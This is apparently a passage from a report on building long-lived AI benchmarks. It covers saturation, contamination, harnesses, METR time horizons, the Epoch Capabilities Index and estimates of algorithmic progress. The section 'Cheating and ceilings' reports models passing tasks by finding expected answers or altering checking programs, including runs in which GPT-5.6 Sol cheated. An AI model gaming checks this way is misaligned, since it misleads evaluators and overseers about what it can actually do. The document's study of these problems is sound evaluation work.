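- a human baseline, meaning measured results from people who did the same tasks
- a fixed harness, which is the software, tools and token budget wrapped around a model during a test
- a plan for replacing it, written before anyone needs it.

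### How quickly a benchmark runs out of room

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026). Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish between strong systems.

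The two scores come from different versions of the problem set. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 problems, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems may have lowered the early score, but not by much. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to solve, a score of 5% on the full set would have been only about 9% on the solvable problems.

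Scores near zero are as uninformative as scores near 100%. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, and nobody could tell from that how far away success was. Six months later Astra scored at least 62.7%. A benchmark with a wide spread of difficulty lasts longer than one that is uniformly hard, but even good benchmarks eventually saturate. Sarma and colleagues note that leading ones often do so within two years.

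Longer tasks extend a benchmark's useful life, but perhaps only by a few years. Suppose the best system can do tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and the longest tasks in a new set take a working year of 2,000 hours. The longest tasks are then 125 times as long as those the system can do, a gap of about seven doublings. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the length of task AI systems can do doubled every seven months from 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. At those rates, the new set would last between 28 and 49 months. Timing three people on each of 20 such tasks, at $100 an hour, would cost $12 million. No single set is likely to last ten years, so planning the replacements is as important as choosing the first set.

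### Faulty items and leaked answers

In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix real faults in open-source software, and automatic tests check each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A programmer who solved all 500 problems correctly might therefore have scored only 84%. A model that scored higher might have been better at guessing which solutions the faulty tests would accept.

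OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training (contamination), so they could recall an answer without working it out. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. OpenAI sells coding models and competes on such benchmarks, so an outside auditor would be preferable. The audit was also limited because it looked at problems where models failed. This could reveal tests that were too strict but would have missed most tests that were too lenient, since models tend to pass those. A fairer audit would draw a random sample from the whole set of problems.

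Keeping test items secret prevents contamination as long as nobody leaks them, but each test run sends the items to whoever hosts the model. METR, for example, will test open models on its private tasks only through a hosting company that retains no data.

Keeping some tasks sealed would let a judge detect leaks. The test designer could write ten batches of equally difficult tasks at the start, lock nine away, and open one each year. The judge would run the year's best model on the new batch and the previous one. If it scored 80% on 200 used tasks and 65% on 200 fresh ones, the gap would be more than three times its standard error, and contamination would be the most likely explanation. Sarma and colleagues also suggest refreshing the tasks monthly or having software generate them at test time. Both make leaks less harmful, but the owner must then show that each round is as hard as the last.

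### How much the harness matters

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, published two scores for Astra on the day OpenAI launched it, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The same model scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working input.

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which is right for comparing models over time. The 99.9% is better evidence of what a developer can achieve with the model, and human-level AI might well arrive as a model plus purpose-built software. A ten-year test should record both kinds of score as separate series. Otherwise, someone could compare an early standard score with a later one that used purpose-built software and mistake the difference for progress.

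Smaller changes, such as switching testing software, can also affect results. In January 2026 METR replaced its own software, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the same tasks, the task length that GPT-4o could handle fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Some of this is noise, but METR found that two of the five models it compared did significantly better with the old software.

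The benchmark also needs a rule for spending, since a model may solve more tasks if it can spend more on each. A judge could run every system at 1%, 10% and 100% of the cost of paying a person to do the same task. If scores rise over time at all three budgets, the systems have improved, but if they rise only at the highest, developers have found a way to use more money.

### How to fit a time horizon

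A time horizon expresses ability as a length of task, measured in the working time of a skilled person. It has an advantage over percentages because it has no built-in maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's original paper from 2025, introduced the measure and put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it reaches a figure:

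1. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task.
2. It runs each AI system six times on every task.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is a logistic function, which can be written as

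p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures that a forum user quotes in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). That gives b ≈ 0.81. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of nine-hour tasks, but its 99% horizon would be only about 30 seconds.

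GPT-5's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon because its success rate fell gradually as tasks got longer. With b = 3, its 80% horizon would have been 86 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. For a ten-year test, the 50% horizon is the better measure of how fast systems improve, while the 80% horizon is closer to what an employer would require. METR finds that the two grow at very similar rates.

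A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI systems usually finish them several times faster, so the figure isn't the time a system works alone. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, not the chance on each one. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

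### Who the machines are compared with

METR's contractors have about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task without knowing the project. METR therefore likens a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire, and thinks that somebody who already knew the code would be faster. METR calculates task length from successful attempts only, so the figures also leave out how often people fail. A fair comparison would fit the same curve to people's results to find their 50% and 80% horizons.

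Long tasks have the weakest baselines. METR's second set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, includes 31 that last eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of these and estimated the rest. *WeirdML time horizons*, a post on LessWrong, uses language models to estimate every human time. It finds that time horizons double about every five months, close to METR's result. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but if language models overestimate human times more for long tasks than for short ones, time horizons will seem to grow faster than they do.

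Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. In METR's revised figures, early GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes, so part of the rapid growth between them may come from the scale.

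### Cheating and ceilings

A system can pass a task without doing it, for example by finding the expected answer or altering the program that checks its work. METR looks for such runs with software and then has several people review them. How it counts these runs can affect the result more than any other part of the analysis. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's June 2026 post gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

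METR said these figures were not robust. Counting a run as a failure because the model cheated may understate what it could have done without cheating, but counting the run as a success rewards the wrong skill. The judge should close the loophole and run the task again. If that is impossible, the judge should count the run as a failure and, alongside the main result, publish the result with the run counted as a success.

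Even without cheating, estimates become imprecise near the top of a task set's range. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the set has few very long tasks and the human times for them are often guesses. This twelvefold range is too wide to show whether the field is on its trend or a year ahead of it. METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

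Choices in the analysis also affect the results for the most capable models more. When METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March 2026, the estimated time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% and those of older models changed less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

METR has already had to extend its tasks twice. It published Time Horizon 1.1 at the end of January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the set nearly saturated. On 20 November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. This update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review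 article. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Linking an old test to its replacement

When a new version replaces an old one, the judge needs a way to convert scores between them. The usual method is to measure some of the same systems on both. METR did this for Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and revised 53. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, lists the 50% horizons before and after, including these:

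| Model | Old set (minutes) | New set (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

If every horizon had risen by the same percentage, the growth rate would have stayed the same. Instead weak models fell and strong ones rose. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms for all seven models with both values gives

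log2(new) = −1.53 + 1.26 × log2(old)

so a horizon of 10 minutes on the old set becomes about 6 on the new one, and a horizon of 200 minutes becomes about 275. The slope of 1.26 is the important number. A slope of 1 would leave growth rates unchanged, whereas a slope of 1.26 turns each doubling on the old scale into a 2.4-fold rise on the new one.

Changing the tasks shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 21-fold at the old rate and about 48-fold at the new one. METR considers the new tasks an improvement and notes that the revised doubling time lies within the old confidence interval. Still, progress could appear to beat a supporter's prediction made on the old scale just because METR changed the tasks.

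METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some were no longer available, and others needed too much extra work or had never been near the frontier. A ten-year test can avoid losing access to models by including open-weight ones, which anyone can download and keep. The judge could store 30 of them in 2026, add a few each year, and run them all whenever a new version of the benchmark appears. Open-weight models don't always match the most capable closed models, so the judge should also test the best closed models on both the old and new versions before their owners withdraw them.

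### Costa's audit of the public record

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones, but Costa found that the public data couldn't support the analysis and published an audit of the data instead. The audit has a cutoff of 12 August 2026 and covers 62 AI systems (27 closed and 35 open-weight) and 12 benchmark versions. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Costa chose the systems himself, so its percentages describe his sample rather than the whole field.

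To relate compute to ability, an analyst needs figures for both from the same system. Costa found an estimate of training compute for 43 of the 62 systems and a METR horizon for 26, but both for only seven. The compute estimate was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon.

That last finding arises partly because Costa's record uses horizons from Time Horizon 1.1. METR's update log shows that it had measured several open-weight models on the first version, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. An analyst who linked the two versions could therefore recover more than seven pairs. The main problem would remain, because the models closest to the frontier lack compute figures.

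Costa also used seven systems to estimate the slope linking METR's two versions, and got 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. METR's January table gives 1.26, as above, and most of the difference is probably due to the March correction, which lowered the newest models' horizons. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to METR's new figure of 131. The distortion is probably real, but its size is uncertain. On Costa's interval, a doubling on the old scale could be a 2.03-fold to 2.62-fold rise on the new one.

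With so few shared systems, an analyst would usually miss a smaller distortion. Costa calculated that seven systems give an 80% chance of detecting a departure from a slope of 1 only if the departure is at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% departure would take 23 to 31 shared systems, assuming the same noise and spread of ability. A wider spread would reduce that number, which is a good reason to keep some weak old models in the collection.

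The choice of scale can matter as much as the number of systems. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more answer options. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.98 on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, 1.31 with raw percentages, and 1.98 with logarithms of the scores. The same six pairs of scores therefore look almost undistorted or badly distorted depending on the scale. A forecaster might not mention which scale they used, so the test designer should fix it in advance.

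His regression treats the old scores as exact, although they contain errors too. Independent errors in the old scores would make the slope look smaller than it is, but METR's versions share many tasks, so their errors aren't independent and the direction of the bias is unclear. Costa recommends a method that allows for errors in both sets of scores.

The record also depends heavily on one organisation. Of the audit's 71 quantitative results, 52 came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. If METR's tasks favour a particular kind of system, all 52 results may be biased in the same way. Costa isn't criticising METR, whose detailed records made much of the audit possible, but a ten-year test shouldn't rely on one organisation's tasks, funding or continued existence.

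### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

Another way to survive the loss of any one benchmark is to combine many. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts AI models and benchmarks on a single scale, using a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

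C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α = 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model two units above it scores 98%. A third unit adds less than two points, so it is hard to measure further progress on a saturated benchmark.

The method relies on overlap between the tests that different models took. If one model took an easy test and a medium one, and another took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test connects them. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best match all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. To anchor the scale, they fixed one benchmark's difficulty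 at 0 and its α at 1. Epoch AI then rescales the numbers for its published index.

The index agrees fairly well with time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that capability explains about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizon. Their formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, between METR's old estimate of 2 hours 18 minutes and its new estimate of 3 hours 34 minutes. They also use the scale to estimate algorithmic progress. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the five authors. But the code is public.

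A single number hides differences between skills. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that uses images. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and averaging does not remove that bias. The formula also tends to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks on which nearly every model fails. Splitting one benchmark into two doubles its weight.

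Sudden accelerations are hard to confirm with this method. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. But they also got a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so researchers should investigate an apparent jump more closely before counting it as evidence.

OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their own versions of the index. The Russian technology site iXBT's article on OpenAI's research agents (2026) reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on its version since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

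The Anthropic figure comes from an outside review by METR, which is better than a company's word alone. But METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. A judge can't use a score that outsiders can't recalculate, so the official series should use public results, a published list of benchmarks and a fixed version of the formula.

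### A panel of five measures

Since each kind of benchmark has its own weakness, the test should use several kinds and report them separately. This panel covers the main gaps:

| Measure | What it adds | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | Whether a system can keep a project on course for days or weeks | Professionals with the same instructions, tools and time, including those who fail |
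| Novel puzzles | Whether it can work out unfamiliar rules | People who see each puzzle for the first time |
| Paid remote work | Whether it can deliver what a client would buy | The freelancer's finished work, graded by people who don't know who made it |
| Research tasks | Whether it can choose questions and judge results | Researchers with the same weeks and computing budget |
| Field outcomes | Whether it helps in ordinary work | Similar work done without AI, assigned at random |

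Long tasks provide the clearest trend, but METR's tasks are mostly technical and have clear instructions. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the time horizons differed greatly. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so the long tasks in the panel should include law, accounting and planning as well as software. Puzzles need little specialist knowledge, so it is harder for a system to solve them by recalling facts. But developers can train for a familiar style of puzzle, so the format has to change along with the items.

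When a benchmark uses paid remote work, market demand determines the tasks. A benchmark designer could buy a random sample of completed projects from freelance platforms each year, with permission from both client and freelancer, and give the original briefs to the AI system. These projects include the vague instructions and changes of mind that test writers usually remove. The price the client paid also shows how much the work was worth.

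The benchmarks should include research tasks because the search version of the fast-follow claim depends on researchers finding new methods quickly. METR's November results suggest that systems are much worse at judging what is worth doing than at doing it. Expert grading is slow. Graders' standards also drift, so each round should include some answers they have already graded.

Field outcomes show whether skill on benchmarks carries over to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how well the company's coding agents do on its own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. As agents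 improve, staff may give them different tasks, which can raise or lower the success rate even if the agents' ability hasn't changed. Assigning tasks to agents at random would remove this problem.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that such data show how misleading benchmarks are. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap comes from the human baseline, because people who know a project may work up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. Allowing for the full tenfold difference leaves a gap of three to four times, or seven to eight months of progress at one doubling every four months. The whole 33-fold gap would be about 20 months.

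Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. If he is right, benchmark trends overstate the speed of useful progress as well as its level. His evidence isn't conclusive, because it covers a few months at one company whose tasks and methods changed during that time. A panel that measured the same systems on benchmarks and in the field each year could settle the question.

The panel also makes it harder for a laboratory to score well by training for the test. Laboratories use reinforcement learning most successfully where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so people should grade at least two of the five measures. Different organisations should own the measures, and none should depend on a laboratory for money or data. If scores on the automatically checked tasks rise quickly while paid work and field outcomes barely move, narrow training is a more likely explanation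 than general progress. Averaging the five measures would hide this pattern, so a supporter should predict a level for each one in advance and claim broad progress only if at least four reach their predicted levels.

Someone has to pay for regular measurements, because volunteers and non-profits can't cover every release. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and by August 2026 its tracker had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026). The judge should measure the three strongest available systems on a fixed date each year, and again whenever a developer reaches the compute threshold.

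## Separating compute from better algorithms and data

Compute, algorithms and training data have advanced together for more than a decade. If scores on the panel rise steeply after developers reach the compute threshold, supporters of the fast-follow claim and people who think ideas are the bottleneck can therefore both claim to be right. A judge needs a separate record of each input and a rule, agreed before the test begins, for how much of the rise to attribute to each.

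### Which compute to count

Analysts usually quote the compute of a model's final training run, but that figure can be badly misleading. For example, OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI focused on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and applied it to a smaller model.

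GPT-5 was still much better than GPT-4.5. It scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a difference of about a year's normal progress. They estimate that a developer using the same methods would have needed about 28 times as much training compute for that gain. An analyst who looked only at final training runs would conclude that methods had become at least 28 times as efficient between the two releases, which were less than six months apart.

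Better methods may well explain much of the gain, but most of the compute behind a model is used outside its final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research and synthetic data, which is training material generated by another model. According to Epoch AI's notes on the estimate, the $500 million also excludes trial runs that test a recipe before the final run.

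Training compute figures also leave out inference, the compute a model uses when it answers. Reasoning models use more of it because they work through a problem at length before they reply. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved as much on some benchmarks as they would have with ten times the training compute. Part of that improvement comes from using more compute for inference instead of training.

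Companies can move money between all these categories. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, while the largest known training run did not grow at all. A ten-year test should therefore keep six entries for each leading developer, as ranges where the company publishes no figures:

| Use of compute | What to record |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | FLOP in the final run, and in any larger model that helped to train this one |
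| Reinforcement learning | FLOP spent on producing attempts, grading them and updating the model |
| Experiments | The developer's yearly total, including failed and abandoned runs |
| Synthetic data | FLOP spent on generating and filtering it |
| Inference | FLOP or cost per task during testing |
| AI research agents | FLOP spent on running them, apart from the experiments they start |

### The compute-equivalent gain

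The usual measure of better methods is the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only C/f(C), the gain from switching is f(C). For example, if the old method needs 10^22 FLOP and the new one needs 2 × 10^21, the gain is 5. The gain is written as a function of C because it may differ between small and large models, but most published estimates treat it as a single number.

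The simplest way to estimate algorithmic progress is to pick a score, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and see how quickly that compute falls. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and found that the compute needed to match it had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that the answer depends on the score. Early methods can reach an easy score with a little more compute, which makes algorithms seem to matter less, but they might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, which makes algorithms seem to explain nearly everything.

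Small samples make this approach erratic. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

Other researchers fit a statistical model to many systems at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho, starts from an equation that predicts a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

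loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The paper then replaces N and D with effective amounts that grow over time. Writing a and b for their growth rates, Y for the year and Y0 for a base year:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y0))

Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute rises by a factor of e^(a+b) each year even if physical compute stays the same. The paper's estimate of about threefold growth a year means a + b is about 1.1.

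In their December 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues used benchmark results instead of loss. Their equation is

capability = k × ln(F) + q

where F is training compute, k says how much capability rises with compute, and q is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, because all the models in a family share the same recipe and differ mainly in compute. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models q rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

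The weak point is k, which is estimated from twelve models. The first two Llama families give fivefold and fourfold annual gains, but Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain. The researchers could not explain the difference and trusted the Llama 3.1 result less, though they had no strong reason to exclude it. Across all three families, the confidence intervals range from no gain to a 50-fold gain per year.

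### Why estimates run from 3x to 60x a year

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. The post groups models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks and measures how fast the minimum compute needed to reach each score fell. The median across score levels is a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

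Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from methods, so the logarithms of their growth rates add up. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve by a factor of g, compute's share of the growth is

share = ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln g)

| Estimate | What it covers | g per year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 59% |
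| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, mostly pretraining | 6 | 47% |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16 | 37% |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 60 | 28% |

Much of the spread arises because MIRI measured a different quantity, catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers learn to repeat a result with less compute after somebody has achieved it. Followers know that the result is possible, can often read how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's outputs. The fast-follow claim is about developers at the frontier, who have none of these advantages, so the last two rows probably understate compute's contribution.

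The estimates also cover different years and stages of training. The 2024 paper's data end in 2023 and exclude post-training, which has since produced some of the largest improvements. MIRI's data include post-training, but some of the models were trained to do well on popular benchmarks, so some of the measured efficiency may not carry over to other tasks.

The figure of 60 is also fragile. At one score level, six models released within seven months imply a gain of 30,000-fold a year, and leaving out that level reduces the weighted average to about 25. In the comments on the full LessWrong post, a critic suggested that the high numbers came from two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When the author removed both, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection and still thought the method overestimated catch-up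 progress, but predicted a fall of about 13-fold for one score level by September 2026.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three lower estimates, all three- or fourfold a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These estimates are less certain than their agreement suggests. With newer data, the 95% interval around the 2024 paper's threefold estimate runs from 1.5 to 64. That range alone would put compute's share anywhere from 80% down to 28%. That paper also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time, which the economist Parker Whitfill argued could make the estimated growth as much as nine times too fast. Epoch AI's overview describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy" and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from two to 50.

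This uncertainty matters most for thresholds stated in effective compute, such as 10^30 FLOP in 2025 terms. Starting from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in September 2025 and growing fivefold a year, physical compute alone would reach that threshold in 4.7 years. If methods also improve threefold a year, effective compute would reach it in 2.8 years, and if they improve 60-fold a year, in 1.3 years. A supporter who uses effective compute therefore has to name the efficiency estimate in advance. Otherwise, the date from which "soon after" is counted could be moved by more than a year after the fact.

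### What the Transformer experiments found

Experiments can separate the inputs more cleanly than historical data can, because the researcher controls what changes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 paper implies for 2012 to 2023.

They began with ablations, experiments that swap out one part of a system to see how much it contributed. They took a small Transformer and varied its activation functions, method of encoding word order, normalisation, learning-rate schedule and optimiser. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach the same loss on unseen text. Most swaps changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

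The gains also overlapped. The combined changes, which included moving from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Adding generous estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters for each token raised the total to only about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

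Gundlach and colleagues suspected that some inventions help large models more than small ones. To check, they trained three designs at a range of sizes: a modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer with four later improvements removed, and an LSTM. They then fitted the curve

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove. A larger α means that loss falls faster as compute grows. They found an α of 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

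To match an LSTM that used C FLOP, a Transformer needs an amount proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The gain from switching is therefore proportional to C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the gain was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one. For the switch from the retro to the modern Transformer, the same calculation shows the gain growing by only about 10% with every tenfold increase in compute, so the later improvements barely depended on scale.

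The other change that depends on scale is how developers divide compute between model size and data. A 2020 paper by Kaplan and others favoured bigger models. In 2022 the Chinchilla paper, by Hoffmann and others, showed that developers should increase both equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction instead of measuring it. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2 times at 10^20 FLOP and 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2023 compute level.

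At that level they reconstruct the following gains:

| Change | Gain | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla balance | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The reconstructed total is still 6.5 times smaller than the full 22,000-fold gain, and the missing part might come from data or from many small inventions. On a log scale, the two changes explain a little under three-quarters of the full gain.

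### How far small models can be trusted

The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, using roughly 10^17 FLOP. Estimating LSTM performance at 2023 compute levels means extending the curve to about 100,000 times more compute than the data cover. The result depends heavily on the gap between the two values of α. When Gundlach and colleagues held the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value and made the gap 25% larger or smaller, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two main changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so their importance is better established than the figure of 3,360.

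The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap. The Kaplan correction is uncertain too, because nobody knows which rule the developers of many older models followed. On the other hand, the study may understate how much gains depend on scale. It assumes a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that estimate sevenfold and 20-fold gains from these networks, growing with compute.

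A well-funded judge could afford to repeat the final runs with a thousand times the compute, since they took three days on eight chips of a type that was already several years old. That would cover over half the distance to 2023 levels on a logarithmic scale, and would show whether the curves stay straight.

### The choice of baseline

If gains from better algorithms depend on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old method the analyst uses as the baseline. For example, a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers could use the same methods every year but more and more compute. Measured against an LSTM, their compute-equivalent gain would grow by about 63% a year even though the methods never changed, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the gain would stay at two, so the rate of progress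 would be zero.

The amount of compute has a similar effect. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues find that methods may have improved only about 20-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 1.3-fold a year. At the larger scale of 2023 models, the same inventions give a 2.1-fold improvement a year. Most of the difference comes from compute, since the inventions would have helped far less if training runs had stayed small. Multiplying compute growth by a "rate of algorithmic progress" and treating the two as separate causes therefore attributes some of compute's effect to algorithms.

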